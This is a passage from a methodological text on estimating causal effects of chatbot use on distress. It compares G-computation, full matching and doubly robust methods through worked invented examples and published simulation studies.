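The usual fitting method, least squares, picks the values that make the sum of squared prediction errors as small as possible. Take a distress group of *n* people in which a share *p* use the chatbot and the average outcome is Ȳ. For any value of *b*, the best-fitting predictions match the group's average outcome, so each person's error is (Y − Ȳ) − b(A − p). Squaring these errors, adding them over both groups and setting the derivative with respect to *b* to zero gives:

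b = Σ(A − p)(Y − Ȳ) / Σ(A − p)²

Within one group, the denominator sums to n × p × (1 − p), and the numerator sums to the same quantity multiplied by *d*, the difference in risk between that group's users and non-users. The common effect is therefore an average of the two group effects, weighted by n × p × (1 − p), which is 8,000 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 720 for the low-distress group and 2,000 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 500 for the high-distress group.

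b = (720 × 1 + 500 × 10) / 1,220 = 4.7 points

| Quantity | Weight of a group | Share of weight on high distress | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATE | n | 20% | 2.8 points |
| Effect on users (ATT) | n × p | 56% | 6.0 points |
| Effect on non-users (ATU) | n × (1 − p) | 12% | 2.1 points |
| Linear model with one effect | n × p × (1 − p) | 41% | 4.7 points |

Least squares gives the most weight per person to groups in which half the people use the chatbot, because an even split allows the most precise comparison. This weighting doesn't depend on whose outcomes the regulator wants to average. Because the model predicts the same 4.7-point effect for everyone, G-computation returns 4.7 points for both the ATE and the effect on users. The regulator would attribute 84 cases among users to the chatbot instead of 108, or expect 469 cases from universal use instead of 280.

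*Targeted maximum likelihood estimation for a binary treatment* (Luque-Fernandez, Schomaker and colleagues, 2018) points out that ordinary regression requires the effect to be constant across levels of the confounders, while G-computation allows it to vary. However, G-computation captures this variation correctly only if the analyst's model allows for it.

A logistic model without an interaction does better here. It fits one odds ratio, about 1.42, for everyone, so it predicts a larger increase in risk for people whose risk is already high. The predicted effects are 1.9 points in the low-distress group and 8.7 in the high-distress group, which makes the ATE 3.3 points and the effect on users 5.7. Both are closer to the true values, but only because the invented odds ratios happen to be fairly similar in the two groups (1.21 and 1.5).

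The model can also have the wrong shape. Suppose risk stays low until a distress score of 15 and then climbs steeply, but the analyst fits a straight line. The line will be too low for people with the highest scores. If most of those people are users, the model will underestimate their risk without the chatbot, and the analyst will attribute the missing risk to the chatbot. Hernán and Robins compare this error to measuring a confounder badly, because in both cases the adjustment is incomplete.

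Some errors in the outcome model change the estimate only slightly. Luque-Fernandez and colleagues simulated cancer patients for whom one treatment raised the risk of death within a year by 19.3 percentage points compared with another. They deliberately fitted an outcome model without the term for how age and other illnesses combine to raise the risk, and G-computation estimated the increase at 20.4 points. They attributed the small error to the model being nearly correct, although chance could also produce a gap of about that size in a single sample of 10,000 patients.

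### Why a logistic coefficient is not the population effect

Many studies report the coefficient for chatbot use from a logistic model as "the effect". This coefficient is the logarithm of an odds ratio that compares a user with a non-user who has the same recorded characteristics. In the logistic model above, that odds ratio is 1.42. The same model predicts an average risk for the whole population of 15.33% if everyone used the chatbot and 12.06% if no one did, for an odds ratio of 1.32.

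Statisticians call this property non-collapsibility. Greenland, Robins and Pearl explain that it is distinct from confounding, because it appears even in a perfect randomised trial. In the earlier example, a product tripled the odds in each of two equal groups, but the odds ratio for the whole population was only 2.33. If everyone had started at the average risk of 30%, tripling the odds would have raised the risk by 26 points, to 56%. But tripling the odds adds most to a risk of about 37%, and less to risks further from it. The two groups started at 50% and 10%, so their risks rose by only 20 points on average.

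An analyst who forgets this may see confounding where there is none. In a randomised trial of that product, the odds ratio would rise from 2.33 to 3 when she added the group to the model, even though the arms were perfectly balanced. G-computation avoids this problem by averaging the predicted risks before calculating their difference or ratio. She can therefore use a logistic model and still report an effect in percentage points.

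### Standard errors

The bootstrap works here much as it does after matching, except that the analyst draws individual people instead of matched sets. She has to refit the outcome model in every round to account for the uncertainty in its coefficients.

The delta method is faster. It uses the variances and covariances of the coefficients from a single fit and works out how much the average prediction would change if each coefficient changed slightly. In the linear model with an interaction, the calculation is easy because both effects are weighted sums of coefficients, 1 + 0.2 × 9 for the ATE and 1 + 0.556 × 9 for the effect on users. The standard errors are about 0.8 and 1.3 points, which give 95% confidence intervals of 1.2 to 4.4 for the ATE and 3.5 to 8.5 for the effect on users.

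Aurensanz-Crespo and colleagues write that the delta method, with standard errors that allow for some mistakes in the model, typically gives wider intervals than the bootstrap. Chatton and colleagues used a third method, drawing many sets of plausible coefficients at random and recalculating the effect for each.

None of these intervals accounts for error from a badly chosen model. The model with one common effect gives an estimate of 4.7 points, with an interval of about 2.6 to 6.7, which just includes both 2.8 and 6.0. With 100,000 adults in the same proportions, the interval would shrink to about 4.0 to 5.3 and include neither.

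### Machine-learning models

An analyst can replace the regression with a machine-learning model, such as a large collection of decision trees. The algorithm searches for interactions and curves, so she doesn't have to specify them in advance. Luque-Fernandez and colleagues recommend such algorithms for this reason.

The main drawback is that these algorithms are designed to predict outcomes well rather than to estimate the effect of use. Most simplify the model to avoid fitting noise, which can easily remove a small effect. In the running example, baseline distress changes the risk by 35 points or more, while the chatbot adds only 1 point for low-distress adults. A tree that left out chatbot use for that group would predict outcomes almost as well, but it would lower the estimated ATE from 2.8 points to 2.0 and the estimated effect on users from 6.0 to 5.6.

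Machine-learning models also need more data than a simple regression, and the ordinary bootstrap may give misleading standard errors for them. Analysts can correct much of this with doubly robust methods, which add a model of who uses the chatbot. A company's expert would also find it harder to check hundreds of trees than one equation with four coefficients.

### Users with no comparable non-users

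G-computation produces an estimate even for people with no counterpart in the other group. Suppose the running example also included 200 adults with very high distress at baseline. All of them used the chatbot, and 70% became seriously distressed. To predict their risk without the chatbot, the analyst has to extrapolate from non-users, whose risk is 5% at low distress and 40% at high distress.

| Assumed pattern beyond high distress | Predicted risk without use | Apparent effect of the chatbot |
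|---|---|---|
| Risk stays the same | 40% | +30 points |
| Risk rises by another 35 points | 75% | −5 points |
| Log odds rise by the same amount again | 89% | −19 points |

All three patterns fit the non-users perfectly, because no non-user has very high distress. A decision tree would typically give the first pattern, since it would treat very distressed adults like the nearest non-users in its data. A linear model gives the second, and a logistic model gives the third. So the choice of software could determine whether the chatbot seems to have harmed the most distressed users or protected them.

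Full matching provides no better information about these 200 people. It would match them with highly distressed non-users, but the balance check would show that the two groups still differed. G-computation has no equivalent check, so the analyst has to look for the problem separately, for example by counting users and non-users at each level of distress before fitting the model.

If a kind of person always uses the chatbot, analysts could not observe that person's risk without it, even with unlimited data. Hernán and Robins accept that analysts can extrapolate if they are willing to rely on the model, but warn that the resulting bias will make 95% confidence intervals include the true effect less than 95% of the time. A more cautious analyst would estimate the effect only for people with comparable non-users.

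### When distress and use drive each other

So far, we have treated chatbot use as a single yes-or-no choice. Most people who use a chatbot decide again every day, and how they feel may affect the decision. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (Folk and Dunn, 2026) followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. On a one-question measure of emotional isolation, an increase in social chatbot use predicted an increase in loneliness. On a broader measure of social connection, feeling less connected predicted more chatbot use later, but chatbot use did not significantly predict feeling less connected. Folk and Dunn describe their analysis as exploratory and urge caution, so this is only suggestive evidence of a loop between chatbot use and loneliness.

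Time spent with other people might play the same double role as loneliness, since having little of it may be both a cause and an effect of heavy use. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found in *Living with AI Companions* that intensive users of Character.AI, a platform for chatting with invented characters, tended to still be intensive users a year later. Heavier use at that point was associated with less time spent with people in person.

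Distress in the second week confounds the effect of second-week use, so the analyst needs to adjust for it. But it is also partly a result of first-week use, so adjusting for it in the ordinary way removes some of the harm from the estimate. Robins designed G-computation for this problem in studies of workplace exposure, where leaving a job both resulted from earlier exposure and determined later exposure.

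Let A₁ and A₂ be use in weeks one and two, and let D be distress at the start of week two, before the person decides whether to use the chatbot again. The average outcome if everyone followed a given plan is:

E[Y^(a₁, a₂)] = Σ E[Y | A₁ = a₁, D = d, A₂ = a₂] × P(D = d | A₁ = a₁)

In the last term of this formula, the analyst averages over the distress that would follow from the plan's first week, whereas the earlier formula used one fixed distribution for everyone. If she had also recorded characteristics before week one, she would average over those too. Exchangeability now has to hold every week, meaning that among people with the same history, the decision to use the chatbot is unrelated to their potential outcomes.

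In an invented example, first-week use raises the chance of second-week distress from 30% to 50%. The later risk of serious distress depends on second-week distress and second-week use:

| | No distress in week two | Distress in week two |
|---|---|---|
| No use in week two | 10% | 40% |
| Use in week two | 20% | 50% |

Always using: 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 50% = 35%

Never using: 0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 40% = 19%

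Always using the chatbot raises the risk by 16 percentage points compared with never using it. Second-week use contributes 10 of those points directly. First-week use contributes the other 6 by making an extra 20% of people distressed, which raises the later risk of each of them by 30 points. The formula also gives a risk of 25% for use in week one only and 29% for use in week two only.

Ordinary adjustment compares people who always used the chatbot with people who never did, at the same level of second-week distress. The difference is 20% − 10% for those without distress and 50% − 40% for those with it, or 10 points in both groups. This leaves out the 6 points that first-week use causes through distress. Averaging over the whole population's distribution of second-week distress still leaves them out, because it applies the same distribution to both plans. *Understanding Marginal Structural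 Models for Time-Varying Exposures* shows this mistake in another invented dataset, where it gives a risk of 59% for people who are never exposed, instead of the correct 66%.

Adjustment can also create an effect that doesn't exist. Hernán and Robins invent a trial of 32,000 people with HIV in which treatment has no effect on final health. Treatment raises patients' counts of CD4 cells, a type of immune cell, and doctors use the counts to decide who gets treated next. If a patient's count is low despite treatment, the underlying damage to the immune system is probably severe. Treated patients therefore score 8 points lower on health than untreated patients with the same count. Without any adjustment, the gap is 13 points. The two-period formula gives an average score of 60 under both plans, correctly showing no effect.

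### Why one round of matching cannot recover the 16 points

Researchers have to match people at a particular time, and neither of the obvious choices works. Suppose 80% of people who are distressed in week two use the chatbot that week, compared with 20% of those who are not, regardless of what they did in week one.

If the analyst matches people only on their characteristics before week one, she leaves out second-week distress. Of the people who used the chatbot in both weeks, 80% were distressed in week two, compared with about 10% of those who never used it. The two groups' later risks are 44% and 13%, a gap of 31 points, almost twice the true effect. If she also matches on second-week distress, she gets 10 points, the same estimate as from ordinary adjustment. A single set of matching weights can't fix this, because it would have to balance second-week distress for the second decision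 while leaving it free to differ as a result of the first.

Matching before week one correctly estimates a different effect, that of starting in week one, given how people usually behave later. If the analyst compares everyone who used the chatbot in week one with everyone who didn't, regardless of what they did afterwards, the risks are 30% and 22.8%. The 7.2-point difference is smaller than 16 points because some people who start in week one then stop, and some of the others start in week two. A regulator who has chosen the treatment policy strategy may want this figure.

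An analyst can also recover the 16 points by weighting instead of predicting. She gives each person a weight for each week, based on the probability of the choice they made given their history, then multiplies each person's weights together.

The two-period formula can evaluate rules that respond to how people are doing. Suppose a safeguard let everyone use the chatbot in week one but in week two locked out anyone who was distressed. The later risk would be 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 40% = 30%, compared with 35% under constant use. The safeguard would prevent 5 cases per 100 users if the people it locked out fared like distressed people who chose not to use the chatbot.

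### Longer periods

Over twelve weeks, there are 4,096 possible plans for using or not using the system each week, and in most studies nobody would follow most of them. The analyst therefore models each week's distress as well as the final outcome. She then simulates a large number of people one week at a time, setting their use according to a chosen plan and drawing their distress from the model. *gfoRmula* (2020) describes free software that does this.

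Each additional model could be wrong. If several characteristics change each week, the analyst must model them jointly, and *Hypothetical Estimands in Clinical Trials* (2022) notes that this is harder when some are continuous and others categorical. A more basic problem, called the g-null paradox, can arise when use affects distress but not the final outcome. Standard regression models for distress and the outcome then often can't both be correct, and in a large enough study the analyst would find an effect that doesn't exist.

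*Smartphone CBT engagement and depressive symptoms* (Luo, Inoue and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to 298 adults in Japan with at least mild depressive symptoms. The app taught behavioural activation, a therapy that encourages people to plan enjoyable activities. People may complete more lessons because they still feel bad, or because feeling better has motivated them. The researchers therefore modelled depression, life difficulties and motivation at week three as both results of earlier lessons and causes of later ones. They simulated 10,000 people under each pattern of use and repeated the analysis on 1,000 bootstrap samples.

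By week six, people who completed many lessons in the first three weeks and few afterwards had improved by an estimated 1.47 points more on a 27-point depression scale than people who completed few throughout (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 2.52). For people who completed many early lessons, completing many later ones had no clear further benefit. Early lessons therefore seemed to matter more, but an ordinary regression on the total number of lessons could not show this. It estimated an extra 0.28 points of improvement per lesson, whether the lesson was early or late.

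The estimates are rough because the 298 people were split among four patterns of use. They also depend on the recorded characteristics explaining why some people kept up with the lessons. For example, someone already starting to recover when the study began may have had more energy for the first few lessons.

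## How the two methods perform, apart and together

Full matching and G-computation gave identical answers in the running example, but their answers can differ a lot in a study with a few hundred people, many characteristics and a model that may be wrong.

Statisticians compare methods by simulation. They invent a population in which they know the true effect, draw thousands of samples from it, and apply every method to every sample. A method's bias is the average difference between its estimates and the truth. Its mean squared error is the square of its bias plus the variance of its estimates, so it is higher when the estimates are wrong on average or vary widely between samples. Its coverage, which should be 95%, is the share of its 95% confidence intervals that contain the true effect.

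### A poor result for full matching

Chatton and colleagues simulated people with nine yes-or-no characteristics. Four affected both exposure and outcome, two affected only the outcome, two affected only exposure, and one affected neither. They generated 10,000 datasets for each scenario, with samples of 100, 300, 500 or 2,000 people. G-computation had the lowest error throughout. Full matching had the highest error for the average treatment effect (ATE). For the effect on users (the ATT), targeted maximum likelihood usually had higher error than full matching in samples of up to 500.

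The table gives the ATE results for 2,000 people. Errors are on the scale of the log odds ratio, whose true value was 0.466.

| Characteristics adjusted for | Error, G-computation | Error, full matching | Coverage, G-computation | Coverage, full matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All causes of the outcome | 0.085 | 0.129 | 94.6% | 82.9% |
| All causes of exposure | 0.099 | 0.169 | 94.7% | 70.6% |
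| Common causes only | 0.092 | 0.205 | 94.7% | 61.1% |
| All nine | 0.091 | 0.145 | 94.7% | 77.9% |

The paper calls these mean squared errors, but they must be root mean squared errors, because G-computation's error only halves, from 0.168 to 0.085, when the sample grows from 500 to 2,000. A mean squared error would fall to a quarter.

The 95% confidence intervals covered the truth only 61.1% of the time, entirely because the standard errors were 55.9% too small on average. Intervals meant to extend 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate extended only 0.86 true standard errors, and a normally distributed estimate falls that close to the truth 61% of the time.

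It would be natural to blame the standard errors on the failure to cluster people by matched set. The published figures suggest a different mistake. Multiplying the spread of the estimates by the reported shortfall gives an average standard error of about 0.090 for all four sets of characteristics. That is exactly what a comparison of 1,000 exposed people with 1,000 unexposed people would give if everyone counted equally:

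√(1/(1,000 × 0.557 × 0.443) + 1/(1,000 × 0.441 × 0.559)) = 0.090

The true risks were 55.7% with exposure and 44.1% without it. Full matching gives people unequal weights, as does inverse probability weighting, whose standard errors in the same simulations were between 0.109 and 0.134. So the full matching standard errors seem to have ignored the weights, even though the paper describes them as robust. Clustering might also have changed them, but there is no way to tell by how much.

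Better standard errors would have fixed the coverage but left the estimates just as erratic. Ties between propensity scores probably explain much of this erratic behavior. Four yes-or-no characteristics allow only 16 combinations, so many people share a score and many matchings are equally good. Some of these matchings contain sets as lopsided as the one described earlier, with one user and 6,401 non-users. When the sample grew from 500 to 2,000, full matching's error fell by only 23% with the four common causes (from 0.266 to 0.205). With all nine characteristics, which allow up to 512 different scores, the error halved as expected. The usual remedy is to limit the size of the matched sets, but Chatton and colleagues mention no such limit.

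The simulation also suited G-computation, because the outcomes came from a logistic model without interactions and G-computation fitted the same kind of model. Chatton and colleagues say their results apply only when the models are correct.

Both methods did best when they adjusted for every cause of the outcome, including causes unrelated to exposure. So past episodes of depression would be worth recording in a chatbot study even if they didn't predict who used the chatbot. In a real study of barbiturates in 252 intensive-care patients, the choice of characteristics to adjust for affected full matching more than G-computation. Full matching gave odds ratios from 1.5 to 2.3, while G-computation's stayed between 2.2 and 2.3.

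### Measuring overlap

Aurensanz-Crespo and colleagues varied something that Chatton and colleagues held fixed, the overlap between exposed and unexposed people. They measured it from the distribution of propensity scores in each group:

Overlap = ∫ min(f₁(p), f₀(p)) dp

Here f₁(p) and f₀(p) are the densities of the score *p* among exposed and unexposed people. The result is 100% if the two distributions are identical and 0% if they share no scores at all. With only a few possible scores, the integral becomes a sum. In the running example, 44.4% of users and 87.8% of non-users have low distress, and 55.6% of users and 12.2% of non-users have high distress. Adding the smaller percentage at each distress level gives 44.4% + 12.2% = 56.6%.

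A single overlap percentage can hide a serious gap. Adding the 200 very distressed adults from the previous section, all of whom used the chatbot, lowers overlap only to 52.2%, although a tenth of users now have no counterpart. An analyst therefore needs to look at the distributions as well as the summary figure.

### Ninety per cent of the scenarios are not enough

Aurensanz-Crespo and colleagues ran 81 simulated scenarios, because a method can do well in most scenarios and still fail in the one that resembles a particular study. The first 45 combined five levels of overlap, from about 20% to 80%, with three effect sizes and samples of 100, 500 and 1,000. The other 36 fixed overlap at about 60% and varied the share of people exposed, how common the outcome was, and the sample size, up to 10,000.

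Nearly every method worked when overlap was 80%, but nearly all failed to estimate the average treatment effect (ATE) when it was 20% or 35%. At overlap levels in between, the ranking depended on the estimand. G-computation did best for the effect on users, and with more than 500 people its coverage stayed good even when overlap was low. For the ATE, it was biased and its intervals were too narrow, so inverse probability weighting and targeted maximum likelihood did better.

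Full matching was usually the worst of the four methods in small and moderate samples. Its bias for the ATE was fairly low even when overlap was poor, but its estimates varied a lot from sample to sample. With 10,000 people, all four methods had similar errors. The code printed in the paper clusters standard errors by matched set, which avoids one possible flaw in the earlier simulation, but it doesn't limit the size of the sets.

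The researchers then applied the methods to two medical datasets. They used the first, of 534 patients with mild COVID-19, to examine whether the prescribing doctor's specialty affected late antiviral treatment. They used the second, of 3,635 patients who had colorectal surgery, to examine whether leaving out a preventive drain affected complications. Overlap was 64% in the first dataset and 70% in the second. Each cell gives the odds ratio, followed by the width of its 95% confidence interval.

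| Method | COVID-19, ATE | COVID-19, ATT | Surgery, ATE | Surgery, ATT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full matching | 0.62 (0.74) | 0.73 (1.14) | 0.66 (0.46) | 0.50 (0.24) |
| G-computation | 0.60 (0.49) | 0.60 (0.71) | 0.53 (0.25) | 0.52 (0.22) |
| Inverse probability weighting | 0.63 (0.52) | 0.80 (0.75) | 0.53 (0.25) | 0.51 (0.22) |
| Targeted maximum likelihood | 0.65 (0.55) | 0.82 (0.74) | 0.53 (0.25) | 0.51 (0.27) |

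Full matching had the widest interval in three of the four columns. Nobody knows the true effects, so the table doesn't show which method was most accurate. In the COVID-19 data, G-computation gave the same odds ratio for both estimands, while the other methods found a weaker effect among the treated. A G-computation model that allowed the effect to vary little between patients would produce that pattern, so G-computation's narrow interval is not necessarily a reason to trust it.

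### An effect that switches on at 0.5

Aurensanz-Crespo and colleagues say they kept the models correct for every method. That seems to be true of the propensity score models but not of the outcome model. In their simulated population, exposure has no effect on anyone with a propensity score below 0.5 and its full effect on everyone else. The G-computation code printed in the paper fits a smooth logistic model, which can't reproduce that jump. If the simulations used that code, the mismatch may explain why G-computation was biased for the ATE and not for the effect on users.

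In an invented example, three groups of 1,000 people have propensity scores of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.6. Everyone's risk of harm without the chatbot is 10%. The chatbot adds 10 percentage points for people with scores above 0.5 and nothing for the rest. An analyst fits a straight line to the users' risks.

| Propensity score | Users | Non-users | True risk with use | Predicted risk with use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
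| 0.1 | 100 | 900 | 10% | 4.9% |
| 0.4 | 400 | 600 | 10% | 13.2% |
| 0.6 | 600 | 400 | 20% | 18.7% |

The line is wrong in every group, but least squares makes its errors average zero over the 1,100 users it was fitted to, so the predicted effect on users is correct, at 5.5 points. For the ATE, the analyst must also predict what would happen to the 1,900 non-users who aren't like the typical user. The errors no longer cancel, and the estimate is 2.3 points instead of the true 3.3.

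Logistic regression has the same cancelling property when the model includes a separate intercept for users, as it does in the published code. Estimating the effect on users requires only one other prediction, their risk without exposure. That prediction was sound because this risk followed a smooth logistic curve in the simulation.

Other results fit this explanation. G-computation was more biased when the effect, and therefore the jump, was larger. In samples of 10,000, its coverage for the ATE was poor when 25% of people were exposed and satisfactory when 50% or 75% were. With fewer people exposed, more of the ATE depends on predictions from the wrong model. The other three methods used a propensity score model of the right form, so the comparison was uneven.

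A jump at exactly 0.5 is artificial, but a chatbot could plausibly harm only people above some level of distress. G-computation therefore needs an outcome model flexible enough for the estimand, and estimating the ATE requires a more flexible model than estimating the effect on users.

### When the outcome model is wrong

Colson, Rudolph and colleagues got the opposite ranking from Chatton and colleagues in *Optimizing matching and analysis combinations for estimating causal effects* (2016). They simulated 1,000 datasets of 1,000 people for each level of overlap and estimated the effect on users. The true relationships included squared terms and interactions, which they left out of their simple models because analysts rarely know the right form.

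| Method | Bias, good overlap | Mean squared error, good overlap | Bias, poor overlap | Mean squared error, poor overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G-computation alone | −8.5% | 0.0202 | −26.8% | 0.2605 |
| Full matching alone | 0.2% | 0.0081 | 1.8% | 0.0221 |
| Full matching, then G-computation | −0.2% | 0.0077 | −1.6% | 0.0212 |
| Full matching, then targeted maximum likelihood with simple models | 0.3% | 0.0063 | −7.8% | 0.0335 |
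| Full matching, then targeted maximum likelihood with machine learning | −0.04% | 0.0073 | −0.8% | 0.0091 |

In this study, G-computation's mean squared error was 2.5 times as large as full matching's with good overlap and 12 times as large with poor overlap. Chatton and colleagues describe G-computation's error as slightly higher, which understates the gap. They suggest that the difference arose because the scenario was simple, with only two confounders.

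The form of the outcome model better explains why the two studies disagree. G-computation outperformed full matching when Chatton and colleagues used the correct outcome model, and did much worse than full matching when Colson and colleagues used an incorrect one. Full matching did better in the second study because it requires no assumption about how the outcome depends on the characteristics. Its propensity score model was also wrong, but evidently good enough to match similar people.

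G-computation had the smallest variance of any method in the study, whether overlap was good or poor. With poor overlap, it was also the least accurate of the five methods in the table, although an analyst comparing only the widths of the confidence intervals would have chosen it. Its bias was almost six times the standard deviation of its estimates, so an ordinary 95% confidence interval would almost never have contained the true effect.

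### What each method does as overlap shrinks

The two methods fail in different ways when users and non-users have little in common. Full matching relies on a few people. Suppose 1,000 people have a propensity score of 0.99, so 990 use the chatbot and 10 don't. Each of those 10 non-users stands in for 99 users. If one of the 10 becomes seriously distressed, the users' estimated risk without the chatbot is 10%, and if two do, it is 20%. If there are no non-users at that score, full matching has to group people who are less alike, which adds bias.

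G-computation's variance changes little when overlap worsens, because the method predicts the missing outcomes from people elsewhere in the data and the model's assumptions keep the estimate stable. In the study by Colson and colleagues, its variance rose from 0.0054 to 0.0074, while full matching's rose from 0.0080 to 0.0210. Full matching's wider spread and poorer balance did at least make the problem visible.

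Analysts sometimes cap large weights or use overlap weights, which give the most weight to people who could easily have been in either group. Aurensanz-Crespo and colleagues point out that both methods change the estimand, as discarding users with a caliper does.

### G-computation after full matching

An analyst doesn't have to choose between the two methods. Greifer recommends using them together:

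1. Form the matched sets and check balance.
2. Fit the outcome model to the matched sample, using the matching weights and usually letting the effect of use vary with the characteristics.
3. Predict and average as in ordinary G-computation, but apply the matching weights to the averages.
4. Calculate standard errors clustered by matched set.

Matching makes the result depend less on the outcome model, and the model removes some of the differences that matching left behind. The running example shows the first benefit clearly. The linear model with a single effect for everyone gave 4.7 points for both estimands, because least squares favoured the evenly split high-distress group. After full matching, the weighted numbers of users and non-users are equal in both groups, so that distortion disappears. The same wrong model, fitted with the ATT weights, gives:

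(800 × 1 + 1,000 × 10) / 1,800 = 6.0 points

With the ATE weights, it gives (8,000 × 1 + 2,000 × 10) / 10,000 = 2.8 points. Both are correct.

In simulations by Colson and colleagues, full matching combined with G-computation performed slightly better than full matching alone and far better than G-computation alone. They also tested many combinations of methods against a real experiment, a US job-training programme that had raised participants' annual earnings by $1,794. They replaced the experiment's control group with 15,992 people from a general survey, who differed greatly from the 185 participants. In a crude comparison with this new group, the programme appeared to have cut earnings by $8,526. Full matching followed by targeted maximum likelihood with machine learning was among the most accurate combinations, but almost every method underestimated the benefit, and most of the confidence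 intervals included zero.

The study also found that the matching with the best balance was not always the most accurate. Genetic matching, which searches for the weighting of characteristics that best balances the groups, usually achieved the best balance, but it discarded people and so gave less precise estimates. Balance is necessary, but an analyst should also check the effective sample size.

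### Doubly robust estimation

A doubly robust estimator approaches the true effect in large samples if either the propensity score model or the outcome model is correct. Greifer describes G-computation after matching as doubly robust, with good balance taking the place of a correct propensity score model.

The simplest doubly robust estimator starts with G-computation's predictions and corrects them using the errors the model made. To estimate the average outcome if everyone used the chatbot, the analyst averages this quantity over the whole population:

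m₁(L) + A × (Y − m₁(L)) / e(L)

Here m₁(L) is the predicted outcome with use, A is 1 for users and 0 for non-users, and e(L) is the propensity score. Each user's prediction error counts 1/e(L) times, so that users also represent similar people who didn't use the chatbot.

Applied to the linear model with one effect, the correction works like this:

| Distress | Predicted risk with use | Users' observed risk | Correction | Corrected risk |
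|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 9.3% | 6% | −3.3 points | 6% |
| High | 47.3% | 50% | +2.7 points | 50% |

The same calculation for non-users, with weights of 1/(1 − e(L)), restores their risks to 5% and 40%, and the ATE is 2.8 points. If the outcome model had been right and the propensity scores wrong, the errors would have averaged zero at each level of distress, so the wrong weights would not have biased the estimate.

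Targeted maximum likelihood applies a similar correction on the log-odds scale, which keeps every predicted risk between 0% and 100%. In the procedure Luque-Fernandez and colleagues describe, the analyst fits an outcome model and a propensity score model, then runs a small second regression to see whether the inverse propensity scores help explain the outcome model's errors. If they do, she adjusts the predictions accordingly before averaging them.

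They tested it on the simulated cancer patients from the previous section, some of whom had only a 0.2% chance of receiving one of the treatments. This time both models omitted the interaction. The true effect was 19.3 points. Over 1,000 samples, the simpler doubly robust estimator averaged 20.8 and targeted maximum likelihood averaged 19.9. When machine learning replaced the simple models, targeted maximum likelihood averaged 19.3.

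Double robustness helps much less when both models are wrong. In a single sample of 10,000 of those patients, G-computation's estimate of 20.4 points was closer to the truth than either doubly robust estimate with the simple models (22.1 and 24.0). Similarly, Colson and colleagues found that when overlap was poor, adding targeted maximum likelihood with simple models to full matching increased its error by about 50%.

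Machine learning reduces that risk but can make the standard errors unreliable. *A Comparison of Methods for Estimating the Average Treatment Effect* (Wang, Wu and Chen, 2025) compared ten ways to estimate the ATT in samples with about 50 treated people. The doubly robust methods were generally the least biased. But when some kinds of people were almost certain to be treated or untreated, targeted maximum likelihood with machine learning understated its standard error and often detected effects that didn't exist. Matching one treated person to one or two untreated people controlled these false positives best, but gave less precise estimates. The study didn't include full matching.

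### Choosing a method

The table gives rough starting points. The overlap figures come mostly from simulations with two characteristics, so they are not firm thresholds.

| Situation | Reasonable choice |
|---|---|
| Effect on users, at least 500 people, overlap above 50% | G-computation after full matching, with limits on set size |
| ATE, at least 500 people, overlap above 50% | A doubly robust method, with an outcome model that lets the effect vary |
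| About 100 people | A simple model with few characteristics, and little confidence in any single estimate |
| Overlap below 50%, or users with no counterparts | An effect for people who have counterparts, with a description of everyone left out |
| Very few cases | A larger study before a more elaborate method |

In small samples, the standard errors need as much care as the estimate. *Bootstrap vs asymptotic variance estimation when using propensity score weighting* found that, for the ATE in samples of up to 1,000, bootstrap standard errors were more accurate than those from large-sample formulas. With tens of thousands of people, bias from a wrong model matters more relative to sampling error, because it doesn't shrink as the sample grows. If several methods then agree, an analyst facing a sceptical company might reasonably prefer full matching, since she can fix the matched sets before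 seeing any outcomes.

Rare outcomes are a particular problem for research on AI harms. The rarest outcome Aurensanz-Crespo and colleagues simulated affected 3% to 7% of people, but in samples of 100, between 8.5% and 15.7% of datasets still had no cases in one of the two groups, and the researchers had to exclude them. For the effect on users, G-computation became unstable in small samples when the outcome was rare and at least half of people were exposed. Targeted maximum likelihood did better under those conditions.

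Suicide attempts and psychotic episodes caused by a chatbot would presumably be far rarer than that. If a harm affected 1 in 10,000 users over three months, a study with 1,800 users would have an 84% chance of observing no cases. Even a study with a million users and a million similar non-users might be inconclusive. If the harm affected 100 in a million users and 80 in a million non-users, the expected difference would be 20 cases, with a 95% confidence interval from about −6 to 46. Changing the statistical method would do little to narrow that interval.

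The propensity score model can include many characteristics even when there are few cases of harm, because it is fitted to everyone's decision about whether to use the chatbot. The outcome model is limited by the number of cases, so it should stay small. Researchers can also study a more common outcome, such as a large rise in a distress score, but they would then need evidence that it predicts the severe harm.

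Colson and colleagues recommend that researchers run a simulation tailored to their own study before choosing a method. For a chatbot study, an analyst could keep the real users and non-users with their recorded characteristics, invent outcomes with a known effect and a realistic number of cases of harm, and see which method recovers that effect. She could do this before looking at who was actually harmed.

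## When an important user characteristic was not recorded

Full matching and G-computation can adjust only for characteristics that somebody recorded. If nobody had measured baseline distress in the running example, all 10,000 adults would have the same propensity score, 0.18, and full matching would group users with non-users at random. G-computation would have only one predictor, and its outcome model would be:

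Risk = 9.3 + 21.2 × use

Apart from chance variation, both methods would estimate the ATE and the effect on users at 21.2 points each, the same as the crude gap. A doubly robust method would do no better, because both of its models would leave out distress. The balance check would not reveal the problem, since it covers only recorded characteristics, and a larger sample would only narrow the confidence interval around the wrong estimate.

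### Simulations with a confounder left out

Chatton and colleagues repeated their simulations without one of the four characteristics that affected both exposure and outcome. The true effect on exposed people was 0.492 on the log-odds scale, and the smallest bias in any scenario was 0.456. With that bias, an analyst would on average report an odds ratio of about 2.6 when the truth was 1.6. The table gives the errors for that effect with 2,000 people when the analysis adjusted only for common causes.

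| Method | Error, all four recorded | Error, one missing |
|---|---|---|
| G-computation | 0.116 | 0.480 |
| Inverse probability weighting | 0.120 | 0.480 |
| Targeted maximum likelihood | 0.142 | 0.486 |
| Full matching | 0.149 | 0.485 |

Full matching's error was 28% larger than G-computation's when every confounder was recorded, but the two errors differed by only 1% when one confounder was missing. A larger sample also helped less when the confounder was missing. Going from 100 people to 2,000 then cut G-computation's error by 33%, compared with 79% when it adjusted for every cause of the outcome.

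Adjusting for more characteristics can increase the error. For the ATE with 2,000 people, G-computation's error was 0.483 when it adjusted for the three remaining common causes, and 0.550 when it also adjusted for two characteristics that affected only exposure. In a chatbot study, having a newer phone could be such a characteristic. Among people with the same phone, differences in use are more likely to come from characteristics the analyst did not record.

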